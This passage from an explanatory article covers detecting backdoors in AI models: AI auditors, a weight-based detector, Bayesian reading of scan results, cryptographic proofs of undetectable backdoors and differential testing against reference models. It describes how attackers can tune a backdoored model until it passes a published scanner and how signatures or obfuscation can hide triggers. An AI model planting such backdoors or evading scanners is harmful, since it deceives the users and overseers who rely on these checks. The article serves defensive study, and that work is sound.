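| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra flagged only one clean checkpoint and Opus 5.5 only two, so a flag from either auditor is a good reason to investigate. Neither gave much assurance that a checkpoint was clean. Astra judged no checkpoint clean, and Opus 5.5 gave that verdict to 47 edited checkpoints as well as 96 clean ones. Each auditor examined each checkpoint only once, so the experiment does not show how much verdicts vary between sessions.

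An earlier trial shows how easily such a test can mislead. A session of Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in one checkpoint and recovered part of the malicious command. But the neuron number given as an example in its instructions happened to be one of the seven. Another session, given the unedited version of the same model, mistook a normal feature of the model's internal activity for tampering.

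### A detector built from weight measurements

Zeng and colleagues also developed a fixed procedure that looks for the signs of the edit without needing an AI agent for each scan. It examines the neurons in the model's last layer. Two of each neuron's three sets of weights determine how active it becomes, and the third determines what it adds to the model's output.

Three of the detector's five measurements are based on how the attack works. The detector finds the neuron with the largest output weights and checks how large those weights are, whether they favour one token, and whether the neuron's other two sets of weights point in the same direction. The other two measurements came from studying how an AI model identified edited checkpoints. For these, the detector searches the whole layer for a neuron whose three sets of weights are all unusually large or small. A simple statistical model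 combines the five measurements into a probability that someone has edited the checkpoint.

The researchers fitted this model on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). The two measurements suggested by AI analysis caught as many edits on their own but wrongly flagged 32.3% of the clean checkpoints. The three based on knowledge of the attack had the same false-positive rate as the full detector but caught only 80% of the edits.

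There is also a mathematical reason to expect some edits to stand out. If the attacker uses exactly one neuron for each token of the command, and each neuron's contribution is strong and distinct enough, the combined size of its weights must exceed a certain minimum. This guarantee weakens as the attacker spreads the command over more neurons. Spreading the edit might not defeat the detector, but it is an obvious thing for an attacker to try.

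The detector's results apply to this particular family of edits. The edited checkpoints in the test set were variants of the same three models used to fit the detector, and three of its measurements were designed around the attack. It also examines only the last layer, but a backdoor learned through fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether their detector could detect such a backdoor.

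## What does a clean scan result tell the user?

Suppose a hospital runs the weight detector of Zeng and colleagues on a downloaded model, and the detector raises no alarm. In their test, it flagged 91.4% of the edited checkpoints. That rate describes models already known to have a backdoor, so it is not the probability that the hospital's model is clean. To work out that probability, the staff also need the false-positive rate and an estimate of how common backdoors are.

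### From error rates to probabilities

If 1 downloaded model in 100 had a backdoor, a rate chosen only for illustration, then 100 out of 10,000 models would have one and 9,900 would not. The detector would flag about 91 of the 100 and, with a false-positive rate of 9.7%, about 960 of the clean models. Only 91 of the 1,051 flagged models, or about 9%, would have a backdoor. The detector would pass about 9 backdoored models and 8,940 clean ones, so a model that passed would have about a 0.1% chance of having a backdoor.

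Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation as a formula. If *B* means that the model has a backdoor and *C* that it is clean, then

$$P(B\mid \text{pass})=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid B)\,P(B)}{P(\text{pass}\mid B)\,P(B)+P(\text{pass}\mid C)\,P(C)}$$

Here *P*(*B*) is the probability, before the scan, that the model is backdoored, and *P*(pass | *B*) is the share of backdoored models that pass. The formula divides the probability that a model is backdoored and passes by the overall probability that a model passes.

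When the starting probability of a backdoor is small, a pass from this detector cuts it to about a tenth. If 1 model in 10 had a backdoor, about 1% of the models that passed would have one, compared with about 51% of the flagged models. Nobody knows how common backdoors are, so nobody can say how close these figures are to the truth.

The next table applies the rule to the AI auditors as well, again starting from 1%.

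| Result of the scan | Share of edited checkpoints | Share of clean checkpoints | Probability of a backdoor afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the model | 91.4% | 9.7% | 9% |
| Detector passes the model | 8.6% | 90.3% | 0.1% |
| Opus 5.5 judges it edited | 56.1% | 1.9% | 23% |
| Opus 5.5 judges it clean | 41.2% | 93.2% | 0.44% |
| GPT-6 Astra judges it edited | 72.8% | 1.0% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra reaches no decision | 27.2% | 99.0% | 0.28% |

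A "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5 is weak evidence that a model is clean, because Opus gave it to 41% of the edited checkpoints. An undecided result from Astra is more reassuring. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often a result occurs with clean models than with backdoored ones, whatever the auditor calls it.

### Backdoors unlike those in the test

All these figures assume that the unknown backdoor is of the kind Zeng and colleagues made to test the scanners, by editing a few neurons. If a supplier planted a backdoor through fine-tuning instead, the detector might not respond to it at all. The model would then pass as often as a clean one, 90.3% of the time. The two pass rates in Bayes' rule would cancel out, and the probability of a backdoor would stay at 1%.

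A user normally does not know which case applies. If the detector responds to a share *s* of all backdoors and misses the rest completely, the pass rate for backdoored models is

$$P(\text{pass}\mid B)=0.086\,s+0.903\,(1-s)$$

With *s* at one half, about 4 of the 50 detectable backdoors and 45 of the 50 undetectable ones would pass, along with 8,940 clean models. A pass would therefore lower the probability of a backdoor from 1% to only about 0.55%. Catching every detectable backdoor would lower it only slightly further, to 0.50%. Widening the range of backdoors that the scanner can detect would help much more.

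Experience suggests that this range is often narrow. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme in which teams competed from 2020 to detect backdoors. One analysis took detectors from three rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. All three rounds used image classifiers trained on artificial traffic signs, yet several detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others. One group of teams, though, produced detectors that transferred better as the rounds went on.

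A scanner may also miss a backdoor of a familiar kind that is weaker than those it was tested on. In one language-model round, every trigger in the official test models worked more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly. The programme's evaluators then tried these detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors made little difference, with a median drop of less than 0.05 in AUC, a score on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. An attacker who gets many chances may be content with a weak backdoor, so results on strong backdoors are not enough to judge a scanner by.

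### What a small test can establish

A scanner's published error rate is only an estimate, even for the kind of backdoor it is designed to detect. The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. A scanner with a true false-positive rate of 21% would still do this about 5% of the time (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05), so at 95% confidence the test rules out only rates above about 21%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would require testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

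Some tests are even smaller. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a detector's results on six adapters, two of which had no working backdoor. The detector passed both, but with only two such adapters, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. One of the two had been trained on five poisoned examples, too few to create a backdoor. The detector was right to pass it, but a user who took that to mean that nobody had tampered with the training data would have been wrong.

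Zeng and colleagues tested their detector on only 35 edited and 31 clean checkpoints, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 77% to 98% for the detection rate and from 2% to 26% for the false-positive rate. If the probability that a model has been edited is 1% before the scan, a pass lowers it to about 0.3% at the unfavourable ends of both intervals and about 0.02% at the favourable ends. A flag raises it to between 3% and 33%.

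These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every checkpoint as an independent case. The 114 edited checkpoints in the full collection cover only six combinations of base model and trigger type, with 19 versions of each. A detector that works on one version of a combination will probably work on many of the others.

### Passing two scanners

A user might run a second scanner. If both scanners had the error rates of Zeng and colleagues' detector and made errors independently, a model that passed both would have about a 0.009% chance of containing a backdoor. If both checked for the same sign, a backdoor without that sign would pass both, and the probability would stay close to 0.1%.

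Zeng and colleagues' measurements illustrate this. The three based on how the attack works all examine the same neuron, so if the attacker edited a different one, all three examine the wrong neuron. Separately, they caught 77%, 77% and 71% of the edited test checkpoints. If their misses had been independent, only about 1.5% of the edits would have escaped all three, but a statistical model that combined them still missed 20%. The comparison is not exact, because the model weighs the three measurements together instead of raising an alarm whenever one of them does. But most of the gap probably arises because the three measurements tend to miss the same edits.

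The TrojAI detectors also tended to agree. Across nine rounds, the average correlation between two detectors' confidence scores was between 0.68 and 0.87, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together exactly. Some of this agreement is harmless, since two good detectors will often both be right. But Reese and colleagues warn that combining detectors with similar errors can amplify those errors. They tried two ways of combining the leading detectors in each round, and on new models the best single detector beat both combinations in four of the nine rounds.

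In a separate analysis of two rounds, combining detectors from several teams produced smaller errors on new models than combining detectors from one team. A second scanner is therefore more useful if it looks for something different from the first. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner searches memorised text for triggers, while Zeng and colleagues' detector measures weights in the last layer. A model that passes both has been checked for more signs of a backdoor than one that passes two weight detectors, but both would miss a backdoor that leaves neither sign.

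### Attackers who know the scanner

An attacker can download a published scanner, run it on a backdoored model and keep changing the model until it passes. If each new version had an independent 8.6% chance of passing Zeng and colleagues' detector, the chance that at least one of ten versions passed would be 59%. If all attackers released only versions that passed, every released backdoored model would pass, compared with 90.3% of clean models. A pass would then raise the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 1.1%.

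This works because the detector is a fixed procedure that gives the same result every time. An attacker cannot so easily test a model in advance against a private scanner, or against an AI auditor whose verdict may vary between sessions.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes the general problem that the defender sets a rule before the attacker acts. Its detector looks for unsafe prompts, not backdoors. A known jailbreaking method that was not designed to evade the detector succeeded on a Llama model for 98% of 50 harmful requests, and the detector flagged none of them.

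Evading a detector can weaken the backdoor, though. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors during use by drawing on a common technique for speeding up language models, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a trigger appears, the large model accepts fewer of the proposals. The researchers trained backdoored models to hide this drop. A small amount of hiding lowered the detector's AUC to 0.82, and the backdoor still worked every time. Stronger hiding destroyed much of the backdoor's effect.

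*EntropyScan* (2026), which scans image-reading models before use, suggests a possible reason. Forcing the model's attention to look normal may interfere with the mechanism that responds to the trigger. In both cases the detector's own developers designed the evasion attempts, and a determined attacker may find better ones.

### Is scanning worth the trouble?

Supporters of scanning do not claim that it proves a model has no backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence, not as a "silver bullet". The scanner takes little compute because it needs no gradient calculations, and a model hub could scan each upload once on behalf of all its users. Routine scanning would catch careless attackers who reuse published methods. It would also force careful attackers to spend time on evasion and perhaps accept a less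 reliable backdoor.

Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam was not convinced by Microsoft's later proposal to use AI agents as auditors. He told ITPro that Microsoft's article left out how often such audits would succeed in everyday use, how often they would raise false alarms and what they would cost a large organisation. He also thought success against experimental edits did not prove much about whether the audits would work against an attacker who prepares for the scanner.

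Zeng and colleagues' paper does give error rates, but they come from an experiment and partly support his objection. A false-positive rate of 9.7% would produce nearly 100,000 false alarms in a scan of a million models, and someone would have to investigate each one. A company that scanned only ten clean models would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The AI auditors raised fewer false alarms, but they had up to two hours per checkpoint, so auditing a million models could take two million hours.

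Kirkwood's objection is a good reason not to trust a model just because it passed a scan, but a weak reason to skip scanning. A hospital choosing between several similar models loses little by setting aside one that a scanner flags, even if the alarm is probably false. Even Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who supports AI audits, warns that no scan can prove a model safe. He told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparing the model's weights with the original weights.

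### When a scanner finds a working trigger

A working trigger is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than a scanner's flag, because the user can run the model with and without the trigger and see the hidden behaviour. The conclusion then no longer depends on the scanner's error rates or on how common backdoors are.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner produces phrases that a user can test on the model. For the fixed-output backdoors in Phi-4-mini, the recovered triggers were identical to the originals. In the Llama-3.1-8B models, their average similarity to the originals was only 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the scanner still exposed most of the backdoors. Zeng and colleagues' detector gives only a probability, so a user whose model is flagged has no phrase to test. Even if a suspected phrase has no effect, the model may still have a different trigger.

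The tester must also be able to recognise the harm. Anthropic gives the example of a sleeper agent that completes a function for storing a user's message in a database. The secure and insecure versions of the function look much alike, and only someone who knows about SQL injection, a way of hiding database commands in ordinary input, would notice the flaw. In the hospital, a doctor might have to compare dozens of summaries to notice that a certain phrase makes the model leave out side effects. The doctor should also try harmless phrases of similar length, because any added text can change a model's answers a little.

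Confirming that a model has a trigger does not establish who planted it, or whether anyone did. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that attackers may be able to exploit these much like planted triggers. The hospital has enough reason to reject a model that omits side effects when the trigger appears, even if the model learned it by accident.

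## Are there backdoors that no scanner can detect?

Every scanner described so far misses some backdoors, and a better one might catch them. However, cryptographers have proved that several kinds of model can contain backdoors that no practical scanner could detect, including scanners nobody has invented yet. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, and none covers an ordinary large language model whose weights the user can inspect.

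### Two definitions of undetectability

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions of undetectable backdoors. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company either trains the model honestly or plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can change any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

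An inspector is any program that examines a model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". If *h* is an honestly trained model and *h̃* a backdoored one, the backdoor is undetectable when every efficient inspector *A* satisfies

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\right|\le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

Here *n* is a security setting that the attacker can increase, such as the key length. An inspector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. The term negl(*n*) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any such power. An efficient inspector therefore flags backdoored models almost exactly as often as clean ones. By Bayes' rule, neither a flag nor a pass changes the probability that a model has a backdoor.

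A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it can't be found by an inspector who can only send inputs and read the answers, like a customer of a hosted model. White-box undetectability means that an inspector who also sees the architecture and all the weights, like a hospital with an open-weight model, can't find it either. This is a much stronger property, because the weights can reveal a backdoor even when the answers do not.

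### A trigger that works like a signature

The black-box result relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to produce a signature for a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A signature for one message is not valid for another, and forging a new one without the secret key would take an infeasible amount of computing.

In the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, the model checks whether one part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original model.

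The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an inspector could tell the two models apart by querying them. The models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so the inspector must have submitted one. Without the secret key, the inspector must have forged the signature. If forging signatures is infeasible, then no choice of queries can feasibly detect the backdoor.

This backdoor has no fixed trigger, because each input needs its own signature. Someone who collects many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one. Microsoft's scanner would find little, because it relies on the model having memorised poisoned examples, and this backdoor doesn't require any.

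The result covers classifiers trained by any method. Goldwasser and colleagues do not disguise the signature check, so an expert who reads the weights might recognise it, but still could not produce an input that triggers it. They also show that a four-layer network can perform the check, so the check could add little to a large model.

Another theorem is that any neural network can be rebuilt at a similar size so that fine-tuning by gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged. A backdoor in such a network would survive any amount of this training. But the network would also learn nothing from the user's data, which the user would probably notice.

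### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed two white-box undetectable backdoors, both for simple networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker trains the network as prescribed on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a pattern in them.

For one type of network, the inspector would have to solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, to detect the pattern. A typical lattice problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two points of the grid. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot solve the relevant versions efficiently. For the other type, the inspector would have to solve sparse PCA, which means determining whether a set of random-looking vectors varies slightly more along one hidden direction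 that involves only a few coordinates.

A client could block this attack by supplying the random numbers and demanding a mathematical proof that the company used them. This defence works only if the client can specify the whole training procedure, so it would not help a hospital that downloads a finished model.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out another weakness of the lattice-based backdoor. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the attacker's, so although the backdoor is well hidden, it gives its owner no power that others lack.

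### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the developer obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might use it to protect trade secrets. The proof needs a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

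A backdoored program does not always give the same outputs as a clean one, so the proof needs an intermediate step. The attacker expands a short secret seed into a longer number that no efficient program can distinguish from a random one. The network contains the longer number, and the backdoor acts only on inputs that contain the seed.

If the long number were truly random, the chance that any seed would produce it is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸, assuming 128-bit seeds and 256-bit numbers. The backdoor would therefore almost certainly never act. The network would then behave exactly like a clean one, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. An efficient inspector also cannot tell the random number from one made from a seed, so it cannot tell the real backdoored network from the clean one.

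For language models, the attacker hides the seed in ordinary text, for example in a pattern of spelling mistakes. When the backdoored model detects the seed, it runs a malicious model instead of the honest one. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable method of hiding messages exists but do not build one.

The inspector in this proof sees all the weights, but every model it inspects, clean or backdoored, has been obfuscated. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical. Developers do not normally obfuscate the open-weight models they release, so a hospital could reasonably reject one that was obfuscated.

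### Pretrained image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on models closer to those in everyday use. The attack works on pretrained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and changes only the fully connected layers.

To define undetectability, they needed a set of clean models for comparison. Nobody has a formula for the weights that ordinary training produces, so they took the original model and added a little random noise to some of its weights. They prove that, under certain conditions, this noise barely affects the model's predictions. The backdoored model has the same kind of noise plus a faint signal in a hidden direction. Any efficient algorithm that reliably distinguished the backdoored model from the clean ones could also solve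 sparse PCA, which researchers believe is infeasible when the signal is weak enough.

The guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures. The inspector's advantage approaches zero as the layers become wider, but the guarantee doesn't specify how quickly, so it can't be used to calculate the advantage for a network of a particular size.

Choudhary and colleagues tested three architectures on three image collections, with ten backdoored models and ten noisy clean ones in each combination. Average attack success ranged from 60.8% to 99.6%. They ran three existing detectors and measured the gap between the share of backdoored models and the share of clean models that each flagged. The gap averaged 0.12, where 1 would be perfect detection. In one combination, a detector flagged five of the ten backdoored models and none of the clean ones, but a gap that large could occur by chance among 27 comparisons.

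An ordinary accuracy test might have worked better. On photographs of house numbers, the network ResNet-18 scored 94.3% with noise alone and 85.2% with the backdoor. A user who knew what score to expect would have had good reason to reject many of the backdoored models. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns what happens as layers grow ever wider. The backdoor would have been harder to detect this way in the vision transformer, whose accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points.

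A backdoor that is hard to detect may still be easy to remove. Fine-tuning on a few hundred clean images cut the attack's success rate on that ResNet-18 model from 80.4% to 3.1%. But on another image collection, the vision transformer's backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time after fine-tuning.

### Computational and statistical undetectability

In the results so far, backdoors are undetectable only because finding the difference between the clean and backdoored models would take too long. An inspector with unlimited computing power could try every possible seed in the obfuscated network and see whether one matches.

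Statistical undetectability means that the two sets of models are so alike that unlimited computing power does not help. The measure is the total variation distance introduced earlier. If an inspector receives a clean or a backdoored model with equal probability, its best possible chance of guessing correctly is

$$\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

A distance of 0.01 would allow at most 50.5% correct guesses, barely better than tossing a coin.

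Bogdanov and colleagues achieved this for deep networks whose first layer is random, stays fixed during training and compresses *n* input numbers into a smaller number, *m*. The inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must neither erase nor greatly exaggerate differences between inputs. The total variation distance is then roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithms.

This backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while keeping the output almost the same, rather than forcing a chosen output. An attacker could use it to make a system treat two different images as a match. Clean networks of this type also have such pairs of inputs, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest trainer picks the secret change first and then generates a random-looking layer that nearly cancels it. The resulting network is almost as likely to have come from an honest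 trainer, so the weights contain very little evidence of whether the trainer knows a secret change.

The undetectability proof does not assume that any computational problem is hard. Only the claim that other people cannot find such pairs depends on lattice problems being hard.

The guarantee is strong only when the first layer compresses its input heavily. In a demonstration on clothing images, the layer reduced 784 numbers to 256. For that reduction, the rough formula gives a distance of about 0.57, which would allow up to 79% correct guesses. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance for particular networks to future work.

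### Do the assumptions hold?

The table lists what each proof assumes. If an assumption were false, the proof would no longer hold, but that would not automatically provide a working scanner.

| Backdoor | Inspector it escapes | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Efficient, queries only | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random cosine networks | Efficient, sees all weights | Lattice problems are hard |
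| Goldwasser and colleagues, random ReLU networks | Efficient, sees all weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, obfuscated networks | Efficient, sees all weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist; for language models, also a way to hide messages in text |
| Choudhary and colleagues, image classifiers | Efficient, sees all weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
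| Bogdanov and colleagues, random first layer | Any, sees all weights | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the owner's exclusive control |

Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. But a faster algorithm for one of them would not necessarily undermine the proofs, because an inspector counts as efficient only if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Choudhary and colleagues note that sparse PCA already has algorithms that take less than exponential time. For example, 2^√*n* is less than exponential but still comes to 2¹⁰⁰ steps when *n* is 10,000.

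A proof that P equals NP would be far more damaging, because one-way functions could not then exist. That question remains open.

The main evidence that lattice problems are hard is that experts have tried to solve them efficiently and failed. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that researchers had studied these hardness assumptions extensively while choosing encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers, and that neural networks had not broken any standardised cryptographic method. If someone found an efficient algorithm for lattice problems, the statistical backdoor would remain undetectable, but people other than its owner might be able to use it.

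### When detection is provably possible

Theorems also show that defence against backdoors is possible under some conditions. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. It shows that, without limits on computing power, defending against the backdoor is then as hard as learning the function that the model should compute.

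If a defender can learn the correct behaviour from clean examples, they can train a second model and compare the two models' answers to each new input. The second model is right on most inputs, so it will probably be right on a randomly chosen trigger, and the disagreement will expose the backdoor. But an attacker who can choose the trigger could pick an input that the second model gets wrong.

With realistic limits on computing power, defending against backdoors can be easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation. Neural networks in general form such a class, because they can implement any logic circuit, including an obfuscated one. The networks that ordinary training produces might form a narrower class that can be defended, but these theorems do not establish that.

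A hospital could use the comparison only for narrow tasks where it can train its own classifier, and a real attacker would not choose a trigger at random.

### What the theorems mean for a downloaded model

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is true of a scanner meant to certify every classifier, since some backdoored models would pass as often as clean ones. But the backdoors people actually plant may still be detectable. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors in its tests, which were planted by ordinary fine-tuning, a method that does nothing to make detection as hard as breaking a code.

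Nobody has proved that a backdoor in a standard open-weight language model can be undetectable to a scanner with white-box access, or that such a scanner could find every backdoor. These models are not obfuscated, do not have a frozen random first layer and are not image classifiers. Choudhary and colleagues say their hardness proof does not depend on the task, but they do not know whether suitable triggers exist for language.

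The signature backdoor cannot activate by accident, so someone with the key has to prepare a suitable input and get it to the model. In the hospital, they might send a referral letter with a hidden signature. A backdoor triggered by a common drug name doesn't require this, because doctors would activate it in their daily work. But staff could also find it by testing the model with a list of drug names and checking the summaries carefully.

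## What can comparison with a reference model establish?

Suppose a supplier offers the hospital a summarising model and says it was built from a well-known open-weight release. The hospital can download that release and compare the two models' outputs on the same inputs. This is called differential testing, and the release is the reference model. If the supplier's model leaves side effects out of its summaries and the release includes them, the staff have something to investigate, even if they never guessed that a drug name was the trigger.

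Testers can compare the two models' outputs, their internal activity or their weights. Outputs are the easiest to read, but they show only what the models do on the inputs the testers tried. The weights include every change the supplier made to the model, but they consist of billions of unlabelled numbers.

### Comparing outputs

Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Testers comparing two models therefore look for differences that recur across many prompts. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, February 2026) compares two ways of finding these differences. Both start with two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

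In one method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group in a sentence. The other method runs all the answers through a third model fitted with a sparse autoencoder and picks out the features that are active much more often on one model's answers than on the other's. The researchers checked the resulting statements on 500 new prompts.

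Both methods detected that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. One statement to that effect applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts but identified the right model every time. The method based on a language model also found that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

Neither method found the hidden behaviour in a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues later established that the model had never expressed this assumption in its answers to the test prompts. The methods did detect side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. A tester would have learned that the model had changed, but not what the training was meant to do.

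A language model asked to find differences may also propose false ones. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, therefore test every proposal on new data. They sort prompts into groups by subject, and for each group a language model proposes one difference after reading about 20 pairs of answers. A second language model, not told which model wrote each answer, then scores how well each new answer fits the proposal's description of either model. The proposal passes if these scores separate the two models better than chance would explain. A statistical correction aims to keep false differences to about 5% of those that pass.

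To test the method, the researchers secretly instructed one of two identical Gemini models to adopt a persona. The method identified the persona in every run, for all 36 personas, using prompts about other subjects. The researchers then compared three modified models with their originals, using 135 groups of prompts about personality and values. On average, 108 proposals passed for a Llama model that had learned from another model's reasoning, and 41 passed for a Llama model in which the researchers had edited ten facts. None passed for a model trained to forget Harry Potter.

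That last result did not hold for other prompts. When the researchers asked the forgetful model to complete sentences, many of them about particular people, an average of 10 out of 50 proposed differences passed. The model's completions were more often vague, unfinished or wrong. Pope and colleagues say their method examines typical answers and may miss rare or adversarial failures, which would include most well-made backdoors.

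### What 3,000 matching answers establish

Suppose the suspect model differs from the reference on a share *p* of all inputs of a certain kind. The chance that *n* random inputs of that kind reveal no difference is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 3,000 inputs gives

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05 \;\Longrightarrow\; p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.001$$

A tester who sees no difference in 3,000 random tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the models differ on less than about 0.1% of such inputs. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 tests.

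The result applies only to inputs like those in the test. If the trigger is a drug that appears in 1 of every 1,000 patient records, a random sample of 3,000 records has a 95% chance of including it. The chance falls to 26% if the drug appears in 1 of every 10,000 records.

Random tests are even less likely to hit an invented phrase, as the earlier calculation for the DEPLOYMENT trigger showed. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers, and 3,000 tests would cover only 3 in every 10²² of them. The search is much easier if part of the trigger is enough to activate the behaviour. Trying all 10¹⁰ token pairs would take about four months at a thousand tests per second.

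### Comparing internal activity

Two models can give the same answer but process the prompt differently. Researchers can look for such differences with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns a common set of features from two models at once. Each feature has separate weights for reconstructing each model's activations. If a feature's weights are close to zero for one model, the feature belongs almost entirely to the other.

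Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn features that the models share, because these help to reconstruct both. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some features for each model in advance. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for Chinese Communist Party narratives that only Qwen had and a feature for American exceptionalism that only Llama had. Adjusting the first feature turned Qwen's censorship of sensitive Chinese topics on or off. In an artificial test with known features, their version found more of the features that belonged to only one model, but it usually produced more false positives too.

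Crosscoders can compare models with different designs, so the user doesn't need the original version of the suspect model. But a crosscoder can learn a feature for a behaviour only if its training text triggers that behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained theirs on 100 million pairs of tokens from web pages and chats. Such text mentions Chinese politics fairly often but would almost never contain an attacker's secret phrase.

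### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Activation-matched fine-tuning, which Haselhorst and colleagues published in September 2026, relies on the trigger for a hidden behaviour being rare in ordinary text. The tester takes a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor, and trains a copy of it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect processes normal requests, but the prompts don't teach it the hidden behaviour. The copy and the suspect should then differ most on inputs related to the trigger.

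The training minimises the average squared difference between the two models' activity:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\left\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)-h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

Here *h*ₗ(*x*) is the list of numbers that represents a model's activity in layer *l* at the last token of prompt *x*, and *N* is the number of prompts. The reference model's weights, θ, are the only weights that training changes.

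After training, the tester runs both models on new prompts and calculates a residual score for each one, which measures the difference that remains. One version adds up the distances between the two lists in every layer, and the other adds up the differences in their direction:

$$s_{\text{dist}}(x)=\sum_l\left\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)-h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\right\rVert \qquad s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\cos\left(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\right)\right)$$

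In a model with one layer and two numbers per list, the reference's activity on an ordinary prompt might be (3, 4) and the suspect's (4, 3), which gives a distance of 1.4 and a cosine score of 0.04. If the suspect's activity changes to (−4, 3) when the prompt contains the trigger, while the reference's stays at (3, 4), the distance rises to 7.1 and the cosine score to 1.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models on 518 groups of ten prompts each. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing the triggers, although the researchers had asked for a few groups on related subjects. The researchers then ranked the groups by residual score. The table shows how close each ranking came to the ideal one. A score of 1 means the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour came first. The chance column gives the average for random orderings.

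| Hidden behaviour | Chance | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Makes sexist remarks to openly racist users | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Turns romantic with users in emotional distress | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.31 | 0.62 |
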